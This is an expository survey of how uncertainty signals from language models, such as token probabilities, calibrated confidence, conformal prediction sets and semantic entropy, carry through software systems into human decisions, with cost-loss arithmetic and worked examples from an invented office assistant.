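# How uncertainty in language model outputs reaches human and institutional decisions

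## What uncertainty is and how it travels from a model to a decision

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that answers a prompt by generating more text. Some of its answers rest on facts that the training text repeats many times. Others are close to guesses, but both tend to appear in the same fluent prose. Organisations increasingly run these models inside larger software systems, where one component looks up documents, another drafts an answer, a third checks the draft, and a person or committee acts on the result. An *uncertainty signal* is anything measured or recorded that a later user treats as evidence of how far to trust an answer, such as a probability inside the model, a score from a checking program, or a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". *Propagation* occurs when a signal reaches a new user, changes form or is used for a new purpose. A *handoff*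 is a point at which one step, model or person passes a result to the next.

### Why a probable wording is not a probable truth

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. An answer of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only about 0.00003, though everything it says may be true.

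A string's probability cannot serve as the probability that its claim is true, partly because it depends on the string's length and partly because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing. If a model gives these strings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, none of them reaches 0.5, although the answer they share has a total probability of 0.9.

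Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect and showed how it misleads. One of their test questions asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. In another example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is asked for the most populous nation in North America, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. It picks "USA" over "Canada", but picks "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A." *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

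Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer deals with that problem (semantic entropy, described in a later section, starts by grouping wordings this way). But the sum is only the probability that the model will *give* the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) separates three distributions that people easily confuse: how a text is likely to continue, what a model should reply, and what is the case in the world. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone asks for the best guess at the next toss. The best reply is always "heads", so a well-trained model will put nearly all its probability on that word, even though the guess has only a 60% chance of being right. The training text can also make these probabilities less accurate, since, as Holtzman and colleagues note, a model learns what people are likely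 to write.

The two probabilities can still agree in practice. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), as reported by Lin and colleagues, found that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompting. This finding covers certain models and one question format, so calibration needs to be checked again for each new use.

### Chance and missing knowledge

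A probability of 50% can describe two different situations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin before it is tossed, where no further context or training data would improve the prediction. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. In the other situation, the answer already exists but the model lacks it, such as whether a company's rules allow a certain purchase. This is *epistemic* uncertainty. The words mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). The two types call for different responses. If the request itself is ambiguous, Lin and colleagues recommend asking the user a question; if a fact is missing, the system should look it up or defer to someone else.

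The standard mathematics imagines many models that all fit the training data, and splits the entropy (a measure of spread) of their averaged prediction into two parts:

*total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models*

If every model gives a coin a 50% probability of landing heads, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it comes from chance. If instead half the models are certain of heads and the other half are certain of tails, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from missing knowledge.

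The split between chance and ignorance is hard to compute for language models because the user normally has only one model. With one model, the disagreement term is zero by construction, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance, including any that comes from ignorance.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also disputed. Many texts describe it as the part that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case where no amount of data from the setting of use removes it, yet a single observation from a different source does. Similarly, in an office, ten thousand more staff questions about travel budgets will not reveal whether contractors may buy laptops, but one call to the procurement desk will. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that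 two numbers, one for each kind of uncertainty, cannot capture the uncertainty of a system that converses over many turns. The distinction still helps in choosing between asking, searching and waiting, but a single percentage does not convey it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A signal is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true. It has *discrimination* if right answers tend to receive higher values than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better.

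Take ten answers, six of them right, and three possible signals.

| Signal | Values | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 99% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| C | 80% on five answers, four of them right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but none of the answers it rates at 90% are right. Someone who checks by hand every answer rated below 80% would check all ten answers with A, none with B, and five with C. They would miss all four errors with B and one with C.

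The Brier score depends on both properties. In a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, the score equals the calibration error, minus the *resolution* (how well the signal separates easy cases from hard ones), plus a term that depends only on the share of right answers. That last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three signals. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24. C also has no calibration error, and its resolution of 0.04 lowers its score to 0.20. B has the maximum resolution of 0.24, but its misleading scale adds a calibration error of 0.324, so its score is 0.324, the worst of the three.

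B is still the easiest to repair, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can relabel its two values. Relabelling A would not make it informative. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for a related reason, which is that a signal may rank answers usefully even when its numbers are on the wrong scale.

Real signals show a milder form of the same contrast. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares signals on 842 questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. One signal was the confidence that a model stated in words, which the researchers converted to calibrated probabilities. Another was the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.037 against 0.070),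 but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate, much as signal A does, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%. A low calibration error alone is therefore no evidence that a signal can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The size of the gap may not hold for the leading systems of 2026, because the models tested had at most 7 billion parameters.

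### The framework of Xia and colleagues

All these measures assess a signal where it is computed. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to the signal afterwards. It distinguishes propagation from three related activities. *Estimation* produces a signal, *calibration* (here an activity, not a property) adjusts the signal's size to match outcomes, and *communication* makes it intelligible to a person. Propagation covers what happens to the signal across all these steps, as it reaches users who may think it measures something else or use it for another purpose.

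To follow such changes, the survey pairs each signal with its context and calls the result an uncertainty statement. It has six fields:

- the signal itself, which may be a number, a range, a label or a pattern of disagreement;
- what the signal is about: an output such as a draft, an input that a decision needs, or the conditions under which the whole system operates;
- what it is for: diagnosis, control of the next step, adjustment of later runs, communication, or assurance (evidence for an audit or a release decision);
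- where it is available: inside the model, in the system's stored data, in front of a person, or in a lasting record;
- whose uncertainty it expresses;
- who uses it.

The qualities an uncertainty signal needs depend on its purpose. For diagnosis, a good ranking is often enough. Controlling the next step requires stable thresholds, and assurance depends more on scope and traceability than on exact numbers.

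The survey then sorts propagation into three levels, according to where the use takes place. At the first level, within the model, the signal arises and has its effect inside a single request. At the second, across the system, other software components act on it. The third lies beyond the system, with users, organisations and auditors. The levels depend on one another in one direction: if a signal disappears at an interface between two programs, no later governance process can bring it back. (The survey also finds that research thins out towards the third level, a claim that a later section examines.)

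The running example is an invented office assistant. An employee asks it whether the travel budget rules allow an exception to buy a laptop for a contractor. The assistant searches the procurement and travel policies and finds passages that cover thresholds for employees but hardly mention contractors. It records this poor coverage and uses the record to decide whether to search again, which is already propagation at the second level. The survey's formal trace follows a different signal, the model's confidence in its draft answer.

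| Stage | Signal | About | Purpose | Where available | Whose uncertainty | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the model | Internal confidence | The draft | Control | Inside the model | Model | Model |
| Across the system | Score for the draft | The draft | Control | Stored data | Model | System |
| Beyond the system: warning | Warning text | Whether the decision can proceed on the information at hand | Communication | In front of the employee | System | Employee |
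| Beyond the system: record | Record of repeated cases | Operating conditions | Assurance | Lasting record | System | Auditor or governance body |

At the first handoff, the score moves into stored data, where the system can use it to stop, branch or escalate. The survey's text describes two fields as changing here, the place and the user, but in its notation the signal changes too. At the second handoff, the employee reads that policy coverage for contractor exceptions "appears incomplete" and that the system recommends human review. The text describes three changes at this step, but in the notation all six fields change. Later, someone may combine many such cases into a record that contractor questions often need escalation, which changes every field except the attribution to the system.

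At the second handoff, the warning reports incomplete coverage, which the retrieval step measured. It leaves out the model's confidence in its draft, which is the signal the trace was meant to follow. An employee who reads the warning learns what the search failed to find, but not how sure the model was. Even in an example invented to show a signal's orderly progress, it is hard to preserve a single signal all the way to the person who decides.

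### How a statement loses its meaning

Sometimes a handoff drops all information about uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command to a software tool contains the chosen action and its settings, and looks the same whether the model barely preferred that action or was nearly certain of it. The next component receives a valid command and may rely on it too much. The researchers call this confidence laundering. *Lost in Communication* reports that when one model relayed another's reply, the uncertainty scores of the two correlated only weakly, even with the relayed content held fixed.

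Xia and colleagues, by contrast, identify three failures in which a signal reaches a new user, who misreads or misuses it. They base these on conceptual arguments and scattered cases in the literature and do not count how often the failures occur, so the illustrations below are hypothetical uses of the office assistant.

*Semantic drift* occurs when a quantity's meaning changes as it is converted to another form or handed off. Suppose the system averages the token probabilities of a draft, gets 0.9 and stores the figure under the label "confidence". A reviewer who reads this as a 90% chance that the answer is correct is mistaken, because the figure measures how probable the model found the wording.

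*Object drift* occurs when uncertainty about one thing is mistaken for uncertainty about another. The coverage score applies to the retrieved passages. If a dashboard shows it beside the final answer as a sign of quality, an answer based on a misreading of a complete set of rules will look safe.

*Role mismatch* arises when people use a signal for a more demanding purpose than the one it was introduced for. A score may be excellent for deciding which drafts a reviewer should read first. If the organisation later uses the same score to send out every draft above 80% without review, good ranking is no longer enough. Signal B in the table of ten answers would pass any test of ranking, but using it this way would send out all four errors.

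## Theory: what a decision maker needs from a probability

An office that skips review for every draft rated more than 80% likely to be correct needs a reason to set the threshold at 80% rather than 60% or 95%. Decision theory derives the threshold from the burden of a check and the harm an error would do. The same calculation shows which mistakes in a probability lead to harm.

### The cost-loss rule

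Suppose that checking an answer costs C, that an error nobody catches costs L, and that a check always finds the error. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong. Someone who checks pays C whatever the answer turns out to be. Someone who doesn't check pays L if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right, which comes to pL on average. Checking is cheaper when pL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

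*check when p > C/L*

The rule comes from weather forecasting, where the "check" is a precaution such as gritting a road. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces the rule to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). The decision threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is the same for costs of 1 and 10 as for costs of 100 and 1,000.

With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is a 10% probability of error, so the user should check every answer with a confidence below 90%. Suppose two models are both overconfident by 15 points. One states 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The user skips the check because the stated chance of error is 5%, but the real chance is 20%, so skipping has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for checking. The other model states 70% and is right 55% of the time. Its stated chance of error (30%) and its real one (45%)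 are both above 10%, so the user checks either way and the overconfidence adds no loss.

The result can reverse for a user with different costs. If a check costs 4, the threshold rises to 40%. The 95% model is now harmless, because its stated and real probabilities of error, 5% and 20%, are both below the threshold. The 70% model, however, leads the user to skip a worthwhile check, for an expected loss of 4.5 instead of 4. Miscalibration increases the expected loss only when the threshold falls between the stated and the real probability of error. The increase is then L times the distance from the threshold to the real probability (in the first example, 10 × 0.10 = 1). Overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence, because a needless check adds at most C to the expected loss, while skipping a needed one can add up to L − C, which is 9 when C = 1 and L = 10.

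The most common summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often each confidence value occurs. It is 0.15 for both models and does not depend on anyone's threshold.

Gaps of this size occur in current systems. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured the confidence of models that return a probability for each available decision. Gemma, an open model from Google, averaged 98% confidence at 79% accuracy, so a rule that escalates doubtful cases would rarely trigger. Kev-9B was underconfident, averaging 47% confidence at 62% accuracy. If every answer had its model's average confidence, a user with C = 1 and L = 10 would accept Gemma's answers unchecked and lose an average of 2.1 per answer, instead of 1 with checking. Kev-9B's underconfidence would add no loss for the same user, because its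 real error rate of 38% also justifies a check.

### Measuring calibration by its effect on decisions

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this observation into a measure. In their example, half of all rain forecasts are 40%, and it rains on 20% of those days; the other half are 60%, and it rains on 80% of those days. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who receives a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one will carry it when the forecast is 50% or more. Correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change any of their choices, so the miscalibration does not reduce their payoff.

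Their *calibration decision loss* is the most that correcting the forecasts could raise the average payoff in any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1. For the rain forecasts it is above zero, because the errors lead users with some other thresholds to make worse decisions. For example, someone who can pay 3 to avoid a loss of 10 will do so when the forecast is 40%. On half of all days the forecast is 40% but the real chance is 20%, so the expected loss is only 2 and paying wastes 1 on average.

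Hu and Wu show that the worst-case decision loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.15, that loss could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.30. A very small ECE should therefore reassure every user, but a large one is weak evidence of harm to any particular user. An organisation that knows what it loses from each kind of error can compute its loss at its own decision threshold, which is more informative than either measure.

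Providers of predictions often don't know how much their users would lose from each kind of mistake. Full calibration would protect all users, because forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who relies on them alone could gain by systematically swapping one action for another (*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, 2026). With many possible outcomes, however, full calibration is infeasible. Each forecast is a list of probabilities, and every list has to match the frequencies in the cases where it occurs. The number of lists, and with it the amount of data required, can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites recent proofs of a similar obstacle for forecasters who learn as outcomes arrive.

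Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore propose a weaker requirement. They fix a group of users, each with their own losses, and consider the decision rules these users would follow if they took the predictions as true. The predictions have *decision calibration* for the group if, for every pairing of a user's losses with one of these rules, the average loss the predictions imply equals the average loss that occurs. This guarantees that no user can lower their average loss by adopting another user's rule, and that each user knows their average loss in advance, which helps when outcomes come late or never.

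The two overconfident models show how this differs from ordinary calibration. For the user with C = 1 and L = 10, the 95% model implies a loss of 0.5 per answer, but the real loss is 2, so it fails. The 70% model implies a loss of 1, which matches the real loss, so for this user alone it passes although it is overconfident.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that ordinary calibration of the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept the answer or report "I don't know" and take a fixed loss. This is the same as the choice between skipping and checking, so ordinary calibration is enough for that choice at any ratio of C to L. A doctor who must pick one of several treatments needs more, because it matters which other diagnosis is likely if the first is wrong. For users with a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, and the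 researchers' correction procedure improved decisions in tests on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their guarantee applies to average loss, not to any individual decision.

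### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

A language model usually produces paragraphs, which may contain many claims and express doubt in words. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for such text in terms of a reader who later assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. For example, when doctors are 60% sure of a diagnosis after reading a model's case notes, the diagnosis should be correct in 60% of such cases.

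Band and colleagues used this definition to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They first sampled many paragraphs from it on the same topic. A stronger model condensed these into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in the claims that recurred more often, and the researchers trained the small model to write such paragraphs directly. They then used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. This reward favours confidence that matches accuracy. If claims of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, the average reward is −0.67 for text that leaves readers 60% sure of them and −0.98 for text that leaves readers 90% sure.

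Human and simulated readers made considerably better calibrated forecasts from the resulting texts than from those of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which the training had covered, though only simulated readers were tested on these tasks. Band and colleagues also checked that the model was not stating its average success rate for every answer, which would have given a perfect ECE without helping readers tell which answers were more likely to be right.

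However, the result depends on the reader. Someone who takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and someone who takes it to mean 85% will make different forecasts from the same sentence, so a text can be calibrated for one reader but not the other. Readers in the experiment were also told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which people at work rarely do.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a perfectly calibrated probability is a safe guide only for someone who knows nothing relevant beyond what the model used. Suppose an office assistant gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and five are wrong, so its confidence is calibrated. Four of the errors are among the ten answers about contractors. With C = 1 and L = 10, an employee who relies on the 95% and checks nothing loses 50. A colleague who knows that the policies barely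 mention contractors, and so checks those ten answers, loses 20.

### Prediction sets

Another approach, *conformal prediction*, gives the user a list of candidate answers instead of a probability. It builds the list to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the model's own probabilities are very inaccurate. The common "split" version, which Hullman and colleagues describe in detail, needs past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

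Suppose the office assistant must rule a purchase allowed, allowed with approval, or forbidden. The office has 19 past questions with known rulings and wants a rate of 90%.

1. For each past question, it computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct ruling. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say this score is 0.85.
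3. For a new question, it lists every ruling with a score of at most 0.85, which means every ruling to which the model gives at least 15%. If the model's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the list contains "allowed" and "allowed with approval".

If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the order of the 20 questions carries no information, a condition called *exchangeability*. The score of the new question's correct ruling is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being among the lowest 18, in which case the correct ruling is on the list. A poor model's lists also contain the correct ruling 90% of the time, but they will be long.

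This *coverage guarantee* is an average over new cases and over possible samples of past cases. It does not mean that a particular list has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. If four fifths of the questions concern employees and their lists are right 97.5% of the time, the average is 90% even if the lists for contractors are right only 60% of the time. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe the method as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Variants of the method can guarantee it separately for groups fixed in advance, such as contractors, but they need more data.

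### Who should want a set

A calibrated probability suits someone who wants the best result on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that a prediction set suits someone who wants protection from bad results. In their model, this person maximises *value at risk*, the level of benefit that an action reaches with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Given only a set, this person should follow the *max-min rule* and choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best.

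Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set keeps everything this user needs. In a single case, one such set contains all the outcomes in which the action with the highest value at risk yields at least that value. By definition, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 95%, so they form a valid set, and the max-min rule applied to that set guarantees the same level of benefit. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) presents the result in this form. But the set in the proof depends on the user's payoffs, so a hospital and an insurer may need different sets from the same model, even though both could use the same calibrated probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one set can serve many risk-averse users.

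They tested the approach on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. The table shows their payoffs for two of the conditions, with two columns of arithmetic added.

| Action | Payoff if normal | Payoff if COVID-19 | Worst of the two | Average if normal is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
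| Additional testing | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

If the set contains both conditions, the max-min rule leads to additional testing, while maximising the average payoff leads to no action. In the experiment, a policy that maximised average payoff took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The method of Kiyani and colleagues, configured to miss the right condition at most 2% of the time, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%.

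Part of that contrast comes from the payoffs, under which doing nothing is better on average than additional testing until COVID-19 is about 43% likely. A hospital that considers a missed infection much worse than the table implies could enter a lower payoff for it, and the policy based on averages would then also order tests at a lower probability. The experiment therefore supports prediction sets more clearly for users who want a guaranteed minimum payoff than for users whose payoffs don't yet reflect how bad their worst outcomes are.

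### The objection that coverage does not say how to act

Hullman and colleagues accept the result for risk-averse users but doubt that it extends to other users. A set does not show which of its members are more credible, so it has no defined best use for someone who cares about average results. In their example, conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only B and C. One person keeps 5% for A and divides the rest in proportion to the priors, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%. Another treats the set as the full list of possibilities and gives B and C 50% each. If a precaution against A costs 1 and prevents a loss of 30, the first person takes it and the second doesn't, although both saw the same set.

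Prediction sets can help experts who partly understand how the evidence relates to the outcome, for instance by directing their limited attention to a few possibilities. An expert who understood this relationship fully would gain nothing from the set, and one who didn't understand it at all would be a poor choice to make the decision. How much sets help has to be tested in experiments, such as those in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), which a later section discusses.

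Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, offer a partial reply. They agree that coverage by itself does not specify an action, and they point out a danger in the max-min rule, which ignores everything outside the set. Their user wants a low average loss but knows only that the set fails with a probability of at most α. The worst average loss that an action can then have is:

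*worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)*

The second term applies only if the loss outside is larger. In the office example, α is 10%. Suppose buying the laptop and requesting approval leads to a loss of at most 2 if the correct ruling is on the list, and 100 if the purchase is forbidden. Asking the procurement desk first always leads to a loss of 3. Buying is better under the max-min rule, because 2 is less than 3. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the value for buying is 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.8, so asking is better. Their rule is close to the cost-loss rule, with the guaranteed maximum α in place of the unknown probability p.

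In the researchers' tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, the method made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives, particularly where errors outside the set caused large losses. The derivation assumes that coverage holds for every input, which the researchers concede is generally impossible, so the support for using the method with average coverage comes from those tests. The user also has to know the worst loss outside the set. The reply covers only users who want to guard against the least favourable probabilities, and it cannot recover the information that the model gave "allowed" twice the probability of "allowed with approval".

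Other work examines which kind of coverage a decision requires. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers outcomes that depend on the action, as a patient's recovery depends on the treatment. It uses a separate prediction set for each action and examines what guarantee would justify the max-min rule in that setting. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) concerns guarantees that hold for each chosen action, which Kiyani and colleagues left for future work. Without such guarantees, a hospital that takes no action in a tenth of its cases could have an overall failure rate of 5% even if half of those cases fell short of the promised result.

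### Which assumptions can a user test?

All these results take the user's costs as known. A record of right and wrong answers doesn't show what an error costs, so someone in the organisation has to decide that. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats this as a form of missing information, because the evidence may support a probability while an unstated payoff makes it impossible to choose an action. It trains a model to withhold a decision in such cases. An organisation unsure of its costs can still test whether its choice changes across a plausible range of C/L. Weather researchers do this routinely. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and a set of many forecasts, which yields probabilities, had value from 0.01 to 0.71.

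The assumption that a check always finds the error is easier to test, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch a fraction r, a check saves only prL on average, and the threshold rises from C/L to C/(rL). With C = 1, L = 10 and reviewers who catch half of all errors, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the comparison to software agents that can ask their users questions. The agent asks when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without needing a threshold tuned for each task.

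The cost-loss rule also takes the probability *at face value*, which is how *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes comparing a forecast directly with C/L without any information about its reliability. Because the rule assumes perfect calibration, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) instead tries many thresholds and reports the best value that a user could have obtained, which is an upper limit and not a forecast of savings.

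A decision maker can use a record of outcomes to test whether stated probabilities can be taken at face value, and a few dozen cases can be enough when the probabilities are moderate. Among 50 answers stated to be 95% likely to be correct, one expects two or three errors if the figure is right and ten if the real accuracy is 80%. Far more cases are needed when the stakes are high. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as having to check an answer, skipping the check makes sense only when the error rate is below 0.1%, and it takes about 3,000 answers without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the real rate is that low.

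The hardest assumption to secure is that conditions will stay stable. Calibration and coverage both describe the cases in the record, and Hullman and colleagues stress that any guarantee is only as good as the match between those cases and future ones. A new purchasing policy can suddenly break that match. Users can watch for changes afterwards, and some conformal methods adjust their thresholds after each miss, but both require someone to learn the true outcomes. The cost-loss rule makes this harder, because a user who checks only the low-confidence answers may never find out how many of the others were wrong, and an overconfident model does its damage in those others. Checking a random sample of them, at a cost of C each, would reveal the error rate, but a user following only the cost-loss rule would never do so.

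## Measurements inside the model

The cost-loss rule requires a probability of error, which researchers can try to estimate from the computation that produced the answer. They use next-token probabilities, the variation among repeated answers, and the numbers a model passes from layer to layer. Most of these signals only help an outsider predict errors, but some also influence what the model writes next. Researchers can test for this influence by changing a signal and checking whether the output changes.

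### Token probability and entropy

At each step, a model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. *HARP* (2024) measures uncertainty at that step by the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, which is the expected number of bits needed to identify the next token. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of one bit, and ten tokens at 10% each give 3.3 bits. A simpler measure that compares only the two most probable tokens would give the same result in both cases.

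An answer usually has many tokens, so its score has to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so researchers usually average their logarithms instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this *length normalisation* has had some practical success but has little theory behind it.

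Even this simple average can rank answers fairly well. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.75 for it on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the model only has to output the number of an option. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly, and the probability of the chosen number had an AUROC of 0.90.

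But the raw probabilities were far too high. The researchers corrected them by *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one constant, chosen to minimize the ECE on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1. If there are only two options and the model gives one of them 98%, dividing the logits by 4.1 lowers this to 72%. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046. Temperature scaling hardly affects the ranking of answers.

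Wording is again a problem in free text, because a model can express the same outcome in different words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups possible continuations by meaning and adds a category for those that express none of the outcomes under study. For example, the reply "please contact procurement" from the office assistant would go in this category, because it means neither "allowed" nor "forbidden".

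### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned grouping answers by meaning into a general method for detecting errors. It targets *confabulations*, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

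1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. It also gives one answer with little randomness, which counts as its real answer.
2. A language model groups the ten answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The procedure estimates a probability for each group and computes the entropy of these probabilities. The standard version uses the token probabilities of the sampled answers. A *discrete* version only counts the answers in each group, so it also works for models that hide their probabilities, and it performed about as well.

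Suppose the ten answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The discrete version gives:

*−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats*

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30 nats even if they all meant the same thing.

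The value of 0.90 describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the user sees one of the six matching answers or the one that no other sample agrees with. To score a single answer, one can use the share of samples that agree with it, here 60% or 10%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. A third method, which showed a model its own sampled answers and asked whether its main answer was true, reached 0.698. Semantic entropy kept its advantage in all three families, but the models date from 2023.

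To extend the method to longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

Mistakes in the grouping step cause false alarms. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some of its answers gave the full date while one gave only the year. The method treated this as a disagreement and flagged a correct answer.

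A false belief that the model repeats consistently is a more serious problem. If the training text contains the same misconception many times, all ten samples may repeat it, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from what their method is meant to catch. Getting the same answer every time is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is true, though unstable answers are still good evidence of error. For example, an office assistant that has learned an outdated spending limit could give the same wrong answer ten times, and an employee who checks only high-entropy answers would miss it.

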